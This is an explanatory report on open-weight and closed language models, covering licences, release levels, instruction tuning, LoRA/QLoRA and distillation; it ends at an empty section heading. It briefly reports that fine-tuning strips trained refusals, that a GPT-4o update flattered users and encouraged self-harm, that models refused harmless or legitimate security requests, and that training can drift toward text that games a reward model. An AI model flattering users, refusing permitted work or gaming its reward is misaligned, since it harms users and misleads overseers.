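# Open-weight and closed language models: competition, safety and the decision to release

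## What model weights are, and degrees of openness

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. It consists of software that specifies a fixed sequence of calculations, and a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine the output of those calculations. Finding good weights for a leading model takes months on thousands of specialised chips, and the result is a set of files that anyone can copy.

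Some developers publish those files. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Other developers keep the weights private and sell access. A model that people can use only through its developer's service, or through a host the developer has licensed, is a closed model. The same developer can offer both kinds. OpenAI keeps the models behind ChatGPT closed but has published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. Open-weight and closed models have competed closely since 2023, when a leaked research model from Meta led to many free chat assistants.

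### How training sets the weights

A model begins with random weights and produces gibberish. The developer gathers a huge body of text, and software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, put the amount at trillions of tokens. For each token in turn, the model calculates from the preceding tokens a probability for every token that could follow. The training software scores these guesses with a quantity called the loss. Over a passage of N tokens it is

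L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A token to which the model gave a probability of one quarter adds 1.39 to the sum, a probability of one half adds 0.69, and certainty adds nothing. The software works out for every weight whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, shifts each one a little in the better direction, and moves on to the next batch of text.

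The product is a base model, trained only to predict text. Some knowledge of chemistry helps in predicting the next word of a chemistry textbook, and Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. But a base model does not reliably answer questions. Given one question, it may continue with three more, as in an exam paper. Developers address this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

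Fine-tuning can also make a model considerably more capable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training. The Chinese company Z.ai made its 2026 model GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning its predecessor, GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models attack hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent, up from 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 under a licence that allowed anyone to attempt the same fine-tuning, although few outsiders had Z.ai's training tasks or computers.

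### Downloading a model and using a service

When a model is offered as a service, customers send text to a computer that the developer or a licensed host controls, and they receive only the answer. The developer can therefore check who its customers are, filter requests and answers, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can also change the model for everybody at once. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outside testers found the updated one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing that model, but it could not change or recall the copies already made.

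That control leaves customers dependent on the developer. The South China Morning Post reported that in June 2026 Anthropic abruptly suspended access to its two leading models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a US government export control directive. Closed models can also refuse legitimate users. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) mentions a volunteer maintainer of free software whose commercial model would not analyse a security hole in the volunteer's own code.

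Someone who downloads the weights avoids both problems. The user can run the model on a private machine, which keeps all text there, or choose among competing hosts. The user can also fine-tune the model without sharing the training examples. Researchers can examine the numbers inside the model as it runs, which a service normally hides. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with making independent safety research possible on a system near the frontier. A user can also switch off any filter that came with the model without the developer knowing.

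How much of this a person can do depends on their hardware. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion weights, which take up some 1,500 gigabytes at two bytes each. Volunteers and companies publish compressed versions that store each weight less precisely, but Cornelißen puts the smallest at 217 gigabytes, with a clear loss of quality. An Apple desktop computer costing a little over €10,000 can barely load a mid-sized one. Most people who want a model of this size will rent it from a hosting company, which sees their text much as a closed developer would. Unlike customers of a closed model, they can move to another host and keep using the same model.

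### A scale with more than two positions

"Open" and "closed" are the ends of a range. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts five years of published systems into six levels: fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system; staged release, which widens access in steps; hosted access through a website or app; access through a programming interface (API), which lets customers connect their own software; downloadable; and fully open, with every component published. Greater openness makes outside audits and research easier but risks harder to control.

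The gradient needs two adjustments for the models of 2026. Staged release should not be a separate level, because it is only a temporary stage. OpenAI, for example, published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019, and by the end anyone could download it. The gradient also has only one level for downloadable models, although their licences now vary a great deal. The following scale makes both adjustments and leaves out models that nobody outside the developer can use.

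| Degree of openness | What the user can do | What the developer keeps | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service access | Send text and read answers | The weights, the records of use, and the power to refuse, patch or withdraw | GPT-3 at its launch |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Also train a private variant | The variant's weights, and sight of the training examples | GPT-3 after OpenAI added fine-tuning |
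| Gated download | Run, change and inspect a copy, after approval | The choice of who gets the first copies | Meta's first LLaMA |
| Free download, restrictive licence | The same without individual approval, within the licence's limits | A legal claim against those who break the terms | Llama 2, nearly |
| Free download, permissive licence | The same for any purpose, including sale | Any data and training code it has not published | GLM-5.3-Flash |
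| Full publication of data and code | Also study how the model came about, and rebuild something equivalent | Very little | Olmo |

The step from fine-tuning through a service to a gated download is larger than the others because users then get their own copies of the weights. Every form of control after that point is weaker than those before it. Solaiman considers gated downloads technically unreliable because researchers share files with one another and no developer can monitor them all. The weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion leaked twelve days after its makers opened a hosted version.

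Licences have a similar weakness, because they can forbid a use of a file but can't prevent it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models although Meta's terms forbid military use. A large company with lawyers and a reputation to protect will respect such a clause, but a criminal will ignore it. Whether a licence is restrictive or permissive therefore matters a lot to business but rather little to safety.

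### Why most "open source" models are only open-weight

Companies often describe any downloadable model as open source. The term comes from software, where it means that anyone may use, study, change and pass on a program, and that the programmers supply the human-readable source code which makes this practical. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit body that maintains the definition for software, has published a separate Open Source AI Definition. It keeps the same four freedoms, each without having to ask permission, and requires the developer to provide three things under suitable terms:

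- the parameters, which include the weights;
- the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the system;
- information about the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Under the data requirement, a developer must share the data it legally can and say where to find or buy data that others hold. For data it cannot share, such as medical records, a detailed description is enough.

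A model can fail this test because of missing components or because of its licence. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* gives the results of volunteers' trials of the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. BLOOM, which a community of over a thousand researchers built in public, would probably pass if its licence changed. Solaiman's paper lists BLOOM as a leading example of a fully open system. Both judgements are sound, because Solaiman's gradient measures which components are available, while the Initiative also considers what people may do with them. Mixtral has the reverse problem, since its French developer, Mistral, released the weights under a standard permissive licence but did not release the training data.

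As with Mixtral, developers who release weights commonly withhold data and training code. Solaiman lists the usual reasons as competition, intellectual property, privacy and fear of misuse. The industry analysts at RedMonk propose reserving "open weights" for models under a true open source licence and using "weights available" for those with restrictions on use. More commonly, and in this report, both are called open-weight.

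The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, finds the Open Source Initiative's definition far too lenient. He argues that training data is the source code of a neural network because it programs the network, so a definition that lets developers withhold some of it makes no sense. The Initiative replies that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche and exclude it from fields such as medicine. Other critics think the definition is too strict, because people who want to change a model start from its weights and have no use for a training run that costs millions.

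The development of GLM-5.3 supports this last view on modification, since its makers also worked from existing weights. Studying a model, however, can require more than its weights. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted new information into the training data of Olmo, a model from the research institute Ai2, and observed how the model memorised or forgot it. They needed the full training data and copies of the model saved at different points in its training, and an ordinary open-weight release includes neither.

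### Three hard cases

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promoted it as open source (Fortune, 2023). Under the *Llama 2 Community License Agreement*, people who share their contact details and accept the terms may use, copy, change and redistribute the model without charge. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the release needs a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Companies that passed that threshold later are unaffected, so the clause in effect excludes only a short, fixed list of very large firms. The terms also forbid anyone from using the model's output to improve other language models, and prohibit uses ranging from weapons development to the operation of critical infrastructure.

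The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* responded that an open source licence may not discriminate against groups of users or fields of work, and that some of the banned fields could be highly beneficial. Meta kept the 700-million clause in its Llama 3.2 licence. Llama 2 is still an open-weight model, because practically anyone could get the file. Even an engineer at one of the excluded companies could have downloaded it within the hour, though the company could not lawfully build on it.

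GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in late August 2026, is far less restricted. Its licence is almost word for word the MIT licence, a short standard text that permits any use, including sale. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the release by the Italian technology company noze, describes one addition. A company that sells access to models as a service, and whose group takes in more than $10 billion over any twelve consecutive months, must pass a security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review involves. Everyone else can treat the licence as MIT. By noze's reading, requiring some companies to ask permission is enough to put GLM-5.3 outside the Open Source Initiative's definition.

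Even without the clause, GLM-5.3 would not be open source, because Z.ai has not disclosed the data behind its latest round of training. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash carries the plain MIT licence, which removes the legal obstacle but does not oblige Z.ai to release anything more. Users do not seem to mind, and by 2 September they had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times. The difference is probably due more to Flash's smaller size than to its licence.

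A closed model is still closed if customers can fine-tune it, though it is harder to classify because they get part of what a download offers. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a variant on them, and the customer uses that variant through the developer's service. The weights stay on the developer's computers, so the customer cannot inspect them, move them to another host, or keep using them after the developer retires the service.

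The distinction between open and closed models is less clear for safety. Fine-tuning can undo a model's trained refusals, and Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies demonstrating this used developers' own fine-tuning services. A developer that sells fine-tuning takes on some of the risk of an open release, but it can screen the uploaded examples, test the fine-tuned model before the customer gets it, and shut it off afterwards.

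## Instruction tuning and the open models of 2023

The chat assistants that spread in 2023 came from instruction tuning, a form of fine-tuning in which a developer trains a base model on instructions paired with good answers. This costs very little compared with making the base model. After a strong base model leaked in March 2023, university students could instruction-tune it for a few hundred dollars, and several groups did so within weeks.

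### From continuing text to answering

A base model may continue a question instead of answering it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's base model. When instructed in French to write a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. When given code and asked what one list in it was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. Both are reasonable predictions, since the internet contains many writing exercises and quizzes. GPT-3 may have known the answer to the code question, because on other attempts it answered about half the time.

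Users can partly get around this with a careful prompt. If several questions with answers come before the user's question, the most likely continuation is another answer. Instruction tuning changes the weights so that users no longer have to write prompts this way.

A training pair might consist of the instruction "Name the capital of Tanzania" and the answer "Dodoma". The software joins the two into a single text, with markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. It then trains the model much as before, but it usually computes the loss on the answer alone. If x is the instruction and y₁ to y_T are the tokens of the answer, the loss is

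L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Suppose "Dodoma" makes two tokens and an end marker makes a third, and the model gives them probabilities of one half, one quarter and one half. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69) / 3, or 0.92. The instruction affects these probabilities, but the model gains nothing by predicting the instruction, since users will supply it. A base model often keeps writing after it has answered, and the end marker trains it to stop.

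### What preference training adds

Example answers show a model what to do, but they don't show it what to avoid, and for many requests there is no single correct answer to imitate. Preference training uses people's choices between several answers instead. OpenAI combined the two methods in InstructGPT, which it built from GPT-3 in three steps:

1. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on them as described above.
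2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score.
3. The fine-tuned model wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

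The second step splits each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers gives 36 of them. For each pair the loss is

−log σ(r_w − r_l), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where r_w is the score of the answer that the contractor preferred and r_l the score of the other. If the reward model scores both the same, the loss is 0.69. If it puts the preferred answer two points ahead, the loss falls to 0.13. The third step carries a risk, because the reward model is imperfect and training can drift towards strange text that happens to score well. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty that grew as the model's probabilities moved away from those of the model from step one.

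The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, they chose InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences. These comparisons measured how useful people found the answers to the kinds of prompts that OpenAI's customers sent, so they did not show that the small model knew more than the large one. Preference training made the model worse than GPT-3 on several tests of reading comprehension and translation, and OpenAI had to mix ordinary text prediction back into the training to recover most of the loss.

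The training also took little computing. Making GPT-3 had taken 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a thousand trillion calculations a second for a day). Turning it into InstructGPT took about 65, under 2 per cent as much.

For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large public collections of academic language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of either model nearly four times out of five. The academic examples were a poor match for what OpenAI's customers mostly wanted, which was open-ended writing and ideas, because they consisted largely of tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification.

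### Having a model write the examples

University researchers lacked OpenAI's paid contractors and its stock of prompts from real customers. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to generate training data instead. They wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with an instruction and an example of a good response. They then showed GPT-3 eight instructions at a time, six written by people and two that GPT-3 had generated earlier, and had it continue the list. GPT-3 also produced inputs and answers for each new instruction. Software removed instructions that were too similar to existing ones, along with other obvious failures, and added the rest to the pool. The process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples.

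Many of these examples were wrong. One of the researchers checked 200 of them and found that 92 per cent of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58 per cent of the answers were acceptable. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on them still raised its score on a benchmark of unfamiliar tasks, measured by overlap with reference answers, from 6.8 to 39.9. An early version of InstructGPT scored 40.8. Wang and colleagues suggest that faulty examples still help because most have the right format or are partly correct. If so, much of what instruction tuning teaches must be the form of an answer. Other researchers soon tested this idea directly.

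GPT-3 was learning from its own output here. The next step was to take the answers from a better model, which is distillation.

### The LLaMA leak

Outsiders still lacked a good base model. Several, including BLOOM, were free to download, but Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, judged none of them competitive with leading closed models such as DeepMind's Chinchilla. Their own model, which Meta announced on 24 February 2023, came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights (written 7B to 65B). They trained the small versions for far longer than was usual. The standard advice was to train a 10B model on 200 billion tokens, but LLaMA 7B was still improving after a trillion. Reaching a given quality this way makes training less efficient, but the finished model is cheaper to run. LLaMA 13B beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the weights, and it ran on a single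 graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that most developers use for language models.

According to Meta AI's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), LLaMA's licence ruled out commercial use, and the company granted access case by case to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that about a week after the release, a member of the web forum 4chan posted the weights as a torrent, a way of sharing files directly between users' computers. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. It also sent takedown requests, and at least one copy disappeared from the code-hosting site GitHub. The leak revived a public argument over open research. According to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023), critics feared that bad actors would manipulate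 such tools, while some advocates of openness expected the leak to push developers into building safeguards.

Hobbyists mostly wanted to see what hardware LLaMA could run on. The programmer Willison logged their progress over one long weekend in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*. On Saturday 11 March, someone ran a compressed LLaMA 7B on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist's computer the size of a bank card, at ten seconds per token. By Monday it was running on a phone at 26 seconds per token, and on Tuesday it ran on an older phone at one second per token.

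### Alpaca and Vicuna

LLaMA was only a base model, so people began to tune it. On 13 March a team at Stanford University released Alpaca and published the full recipe in *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). On 30 March a group from several universities released Vicuna, described in *Vicuna* (LMSYS, 2023). In May a University of Washington team released Guanaco, using a method from *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) that could tune the largest LLaMA on one GPU.

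| | Alpaca | Vicuna | Guanaco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described by | Taori and colleagues | LMSYS | Dettmers and colleagues |
| Base model | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 65B, for the largest version |
| Source of the examples | OpenAI's text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT | Conversations by volunteers of the OpenAssistant project |
| Number of examples | 52,000 | About 70,000 | About 9,000 |
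| Time and cost | Under $500 for data; under $100 for three hours on eight GPUs | About $300 for a day on eight GPUs | 24 hours on one GPU with 48 GB of memory |
| Judges | Five of the authors, who did not know which model wrote which answer | GPT-4, on 80 questions | GPT-4 and paid human raters on the same 80 questions; GPT-4 on 953 more |
| Headline result | 90 wins to 89 against text-davinci-003 | 92 per cent of ChatGPT's total score | 99.3 per cent of ChatGPT's score |

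Alpaca's makers reused the 175 starting tasks from Self-Instruct but generated the new examples with text-davinci-003, a later InstructGPT model that had undergone preference training. The change of model seems to have mattered. When Dettmers and colleagues later tuned LLaMA 13B on each dataset, the Alpaca version reached 69 per cent of ChatGPT's score and the Self-Instruct version 49 per cent.

Alpaca was cheap to produce because Meta had already paid to train the base model. That training took about 82,000 GPU-hours, while fine-tuning Alpaca took 24, or three hours on eight GPUs.

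Alpaca's 90 wins to 89 against text-davinci-003 should not carry much weight. With so few comparisons, the result is consistent with Alpaca winning anywhere from 43 to 58 per cent of the time, and its developers did the judging themselves. LMSYS also thought the test questions were too easy to distinguish good chatbots. Alpaca made things up more often than text-davinci-003, and it wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. The team soon closed its public demonstration, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters.

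LMSYS trained Vicuna on whole conversations in which real people had asked the questions, and the model could handle texts four times as long as Alpaca could. LMSYS also replaced the human judges with GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, which read two chatbots' answers to a question side by side and gave each a score out of ten. LMSYS called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific", and the published scores were inconsistent. Vicuna's answers earned 704 points when GPT-4 read them next to Alpaca's, but the same answers earned only 638 next to ChatGPT's. The order of the answers also affected the scores. In a later test by Dettmers and colleagues, Vicuna got 99 per cent of ChatGPT's score when its answer came first and 91 per cent when it came second. LMSYS later published a more careful study of the method, and using one model to grade another became common practice.

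Scores of this kind persuaded many people, including a Google employee whose memo leaked in May, that open models had almost caught up. The scores did not establish that the models could do what ChatGPT did, since a judge that reads quickly may reward confidence and good formatting.

### Examples that businesses could use

Companies could not lawfully build products on Alpaca or Vicuna because LLaMA's licence banned commercial use and OpenAI's terms forbade using its models' output to develop competitors. Databricks, an American data company, set out to avoid both restrictions. Its *Hello Dolly*, published on 24 March 2023, reported that even open models several years old would follow instructions surprisingly well after a little tuning. Using an older open model avoided LLaMA's licence, but the examples used for tuning were still subject to OpenAI's terms.

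Databricks asked its own staff to write the training examples for Dolly 2.0, which came out in April. Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) describes the appeal to 5,000 employees for questions and answers, summaries and creative prose. "We're trying to show the model how to behave," the chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, said. Employees wrote about 15,000 prompt-and-response pairs. Willison (2023) found this version much more interesting than the first, because Databricks published the pairs under a Creative Commons licence and the base model, Pythia, was open too. Dolly 2.0 itself was rather weak. Its entry in Microsoft Azure's catalogue, *databricks-dolly-v2-12b*, describes it as "not a state-of-the-art model", though much better at following instructions than Pythia.

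OpenAssistant recruited volunteers from the public to write conversations in many languages, playing both the user and the assistant, and to rank one another's replies. The rules forbade them to paste in text from GPT models. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) presents the dataset as a way to open up research on human preferences, which until then had depended on data that companies mostly kept private. The project also trained its own chatbot, but the dataset was more influential, largely because Guanaco's makers used it.

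### Tuning a large model on one GPU

Alpaca's method worked for a model with 7 billion weights, but ordinary fine-tuning of LLaMA 65B takes more than 780 gigabytes of GPU memory. That is about 12 bytes per weight, although storing a weight takes only two. Most of the rest holds each weight's gradient, which measures how a small change in the weight would alter the loss, and running averages of the gradient and of its square. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) identifies the memory for those averages as a key reason for developing low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that needs less memory.

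Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from a guess about fine-tuning. A language model stores most of its weights in large rectangular tables, or matrices, and fine-tuning changes every number in them. Hu and colleagues, who worked at Microsoft, suspected that the change itself was simple enough to write down with far fewer numbers. They left the original matrix W₀ untouched and trained two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they added to it:

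W = W₀ + BA

Many of the matrices in LLaMA 7B are 4,096 by 4,096, so each contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. Together they contain 65,536 numbers to train, one for every 256 in the original matrix. Multiplying B by A gives a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so the method can change every weight, but only in combinations of eight patterns. Adapting two such matrices in each of the model's 32 layers means training about 4.2 million numbers, compared with 6.7 billion in the full model.

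B starts as all zeros, so the model is unchanged when training begins. Hu and colleagues also multiply BA by a fixed constant, which in practice works much like a learning rate. After training, the user can add BA to W₀ permanently, and the tuned model then runs as fast as the original. The user can also keep B and A in a separate file, called an adapter. For GPT-3 the adapter was 35 megabytes, compared with 350 gigabytes for a full copy of the model, so someone who already has the base model can download a new version of it in seconds.

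LoRA still requires the whole base model to sit in GPU memory, which for LLaMA 65B means 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. QLoRA, the method behind Guanaco, compresses the base model first. It divides the weights into blocks of 64, scales each block to fit between −1 and 1, and rounds every weight to the nearest of 16 fixed levels, which takes four bits to store. Trained weights cluster around zero in a bell curve, so Dettmers and colleagues placed the levels closer together near zero. They also compressed the scaling factors, which saved another 3 gigabytes on the largest model. During training, the software restores compressed weights to 16 bits when a calculation needs them, but adjusts only the adapters. QLoRA reduced the memory needed to fine-tune LLaMA 65B to less than 48 gigabytes, the capacity of a single professional GPU. The 33B version could be trained on a 24-gigabyte consumer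 card in less than twelve hours.

Dettmers and colleagues also corrected the earlier method of Hu and colleagues, who had adapted only the matrices of the attention mechanism, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, and usually just two of the four in each layer. On LLaMA 7B this fell short of full fine-tuning. Adapters on all the large matrices in every layer matched it, while the choice of rank made almost no difference. Researchers have since proposed many refinements but kept the basic approach. *A Survey on LoRA of Large Language Models* (Mao, Ge and colleagues, 2024) has a category for variants meant to improve LoRA's results on particular tasks. According to *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025), QLoRA quickly became a standard technique among people who tune LLaMA models.

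Guanaco's score of 99.3 per cent has a margin of error of 4.4 points. Human raters who compared answers to the 80 questions preferred Guanaco to ChatGPT overall. On the 953 prompts from OpenAssistant, GPT-4 rated ChatGPT very slightly higher. Human raters ranked the smallest Guanaco third of eight chatbots, but GPT-4 ranked it last. Dettmers and colleagues concluded that the chatbot benchmarks of the time were not trustworthy. They also looked for failures and found that Guanaco confidently named the wrong singer when the question was obscure, and sometimes refused harmless requests, such as reversing the words of a sentence.

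The comparison of training sets is more reliable, because the base model and method stayed the same. LLaMA 13B tuned on the 9,000 OpenAssistant conversations reached 90 per cent of ChatGPT's score. Tuned on 450,000 examples from a newer version of FLAN, it reached 47 per cent, the lowest result among the eight sets tested. But the FLAN set produced the best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. As with InstructGPT, tuning improved performance on tasks that resembled the training examples.

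### Llama 2 and Mistral

From the summer of 2023, the companies that made open base models increasingly did the tuning themselves. In July, Meta released Llama 2 as a base model and as a chat model that had undergone instruction tuning and preference training. Businesses could use either, within the limits of the licence. In September, Mistral, then a new company, released a 7-billion-weight model and an instruction-tuned version under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. In December, it released the larger Mixtral, which uses only some of its weights for each token and so runs faster than a model of the same size that uses them all.

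These releases removed the legal difficulties of the spring. Anyone could now download a finished chat assistant, or take a base model and lawfully tune and sell their own. Users also benefited from a large company's investment in preference data, which the $600 spent on Alpaca had not covered.

### How much tuning teaches

In May 2023 researchers from Meta and several universities tested how few examples instruction tuning needs. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned LLaMA 65B on 1,000 examples, with no preference training. They took 750 from online sources, mainly the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and the how-to site wikiHow, and filtered them for quality. They wrote another 200 in the tone of a helpful assistant and adapted the last 50 from an academic collection.

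Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 new prompts with those of other chatbots. They rated LIMA's answer as good or better in 43 per cent of cases against GPT-4, 58 per cent against Google's Bard and 65 per cent against OpenAI's text-davinci-003. LIMA also did better than a 65B version of Alpaca, which was trained on 52 times as many examples. In an experiment on the 7B model, varied prompts and well-filtered answers both improved the results, but more examples of the same sort did not.

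Zhou and colleagues explained this with the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities while learning to predict text, and that tuning mainly teaches it which format and style to use with people. The Guanaco experiments give this some independent support. LLaMA 65B scored 63.4 per cent on MMLU before tuning and between 56.7 and 63.9 after tuning on each of the eight sets, so none of them made it noticeably more knowledgeable. The smallest model is a partial exception. Tuning on FLAN raised its score from 35.1 to 44.5, though some of that gain may come from practice with exam-style questions.

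LIMA's own evidence is weaker than it first appears. Crowd workers comparing two answers notice style more easily than errors, so a model that had learned only style would do well. "As good as or better" includes ties, and GPT-4's answer was rated better in 57 per cent of cases. The thousand training examples also did not make the model reliably safe. Only 13 showed it how to refuse a harmful request, and it responded safely to just six of ten prompts with malicious intent.

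The practical advice has held up well, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teaches that a small, varied and carefully chosen set can work better than a large one. Later researchers found that people need not choose the examples themselves. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on LIMA, took existing web pages as the answers and had a model write an instruction to fit each one. The same model then picked out the best pairs. After two rounds, their version of LLaMA beat every other non-distilled LLaMA-based model on the Alpaca leaderboard.

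The broader hypothesis has held up less well. It was a reasonable description of fine-tuning in 2023, when models were trained for a few hours to imitate good answers. Developers now spend far more on this stage, much of it on reinforcement learning with tasks whose results a computer can check. Fine-tuning GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3, for example, more than doubled the model's score for attacking hardened software, and a gain that large is hard to attribute to format.

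## Distillation: what can be copied from a closed model's answers

Alpaca and Vicuna were trained to act as assistants using text written by OpenAI's models. This method, called distillation, trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes it in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) as a cheap way to transfer abilities from a large model to a smaller one with little loss. Closed developers use distillation themselves, but they also sell their models' answers to the public, and competitors can train on those answers too.

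### Copying answers without copying weights

In its original form, distillation uses more than the teacher's text. At each step the teacher calculates a probability for every token that could come next, and the student learns to match all of them. If q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and p(v) is the student's, the loss at that step is

L = −Σ q(v) log p(v)

where the sum runs over every token the models know. Suppose the teacher is naming the capital of Tanzania and gives "Dodoma" a probability of 0.9 and "Dar es Salaam" 0.08 (treating each name as one token). The student learns the right answer, the likeliest mistake, and roughly how confident to be. A customer of a closed model usually receives only the word "Dodoma". The loss then shrinks to −log p(Dodoma), as in ordinary fine-tuning. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*,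 call this weaker procedure imitation, but most people now call both distillation.

Someone who steals a model's weights has the same model and can run it immediately. Distillation instead trains a separate base model on the teacher's answers, without access to the teacher's weights. The resulting model resembles the teacher mainly in the areas covered by those answers.

The boundary between distillation and training on public text is less clear. The web now contains a lot of chatbot writing, so anyone who trains on recent web pages trains on some of it by accident. Vicuna's makers also took text from the web, but they chose it because ChatGPT had written the answers. That makes it distillation, even though they did not need to send ChatGPT any questions themselves.

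Distillation works the same way whether or not the model's developer permits it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that leading developers routinely distil their own models into cheaper versions for customers. The company objects when a competitor covertly distils another developer's model.

### The argument that copying is cheap

If distillation works well enough, a closed developer cannot stay ahead for long. The argument depends on four claims:

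- Anyone who can pay for answers, or find them online, can collect them in bulk.
- A student trained on enough answers acquires the abilities behind them.
- Collecting answers and training on them costs far less than building the teacher.
- The seller cannot prevent this without spoiling the product for honest customers.

Collecting answers was easy in 2023, when users were posting them by the tens of thousands. The claim about cost is true only of the fine-tuning, since the base model is far more expensive. Gudibande and colleagues noted in 2023 that existing defences against copying often damaged the product too much to be practical, though Anthropic and OpenAI reported effective ones in late 2026. The most important question is whether abilities really pass from teacher to student, which the same researchers tested in May 2023.

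### Imitations of ChatGPT

The team, based at the University of California, Berkeley, trained GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights, and LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion, to imitate ChatGPT. The main training set combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from an academic collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat servers. The researchers varied the amount of data, up to 150 million tokens, and the size of the imitating model to see how each affected the results.

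About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70 per cent of the students' answers as equal or better, which surprised the researchers. But the ratings soon stopped rising with more training data. The prompts left out programming and foreign languages because crowd workers could not check those answers reliably.

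On automatic tests, however, the imitation models did no better than their base models at programming or on the MMLU exam. They did worse on Natural Questions, which tests facts that can be found in Wikipedia. Gudibande and colleagues then tried a narrower training set of 6,000 short trivia questions and answers, which ChatGPT generated in the style of Natural Questions.

| Score on Natural Questions | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
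|---|---|---|
| Before imitation training | 17 | 20 |
| After training on varied conversations | 10 | 15 |
| After training on similar trivia questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so training on the narrow set closed 7 of the 11 points between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT. Some of that gain probably came from format, because the test requires an exact match with a short answer, which favours a model trained on short answers over one trained on conversation. But format does not explain why the varied conversations failed to help on a multiple-choice exam. Moving to a larger base model improved results far more than adding conversations did, and Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should work on better base models.

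The largest student in their experiment had 13 billion weights, and the researchers trained it only to reproduce finished answers, two limits that mattered later. They noted that using the teacher to guide reinforcement learning might work better.

### Why style is easier to copy than knowledge

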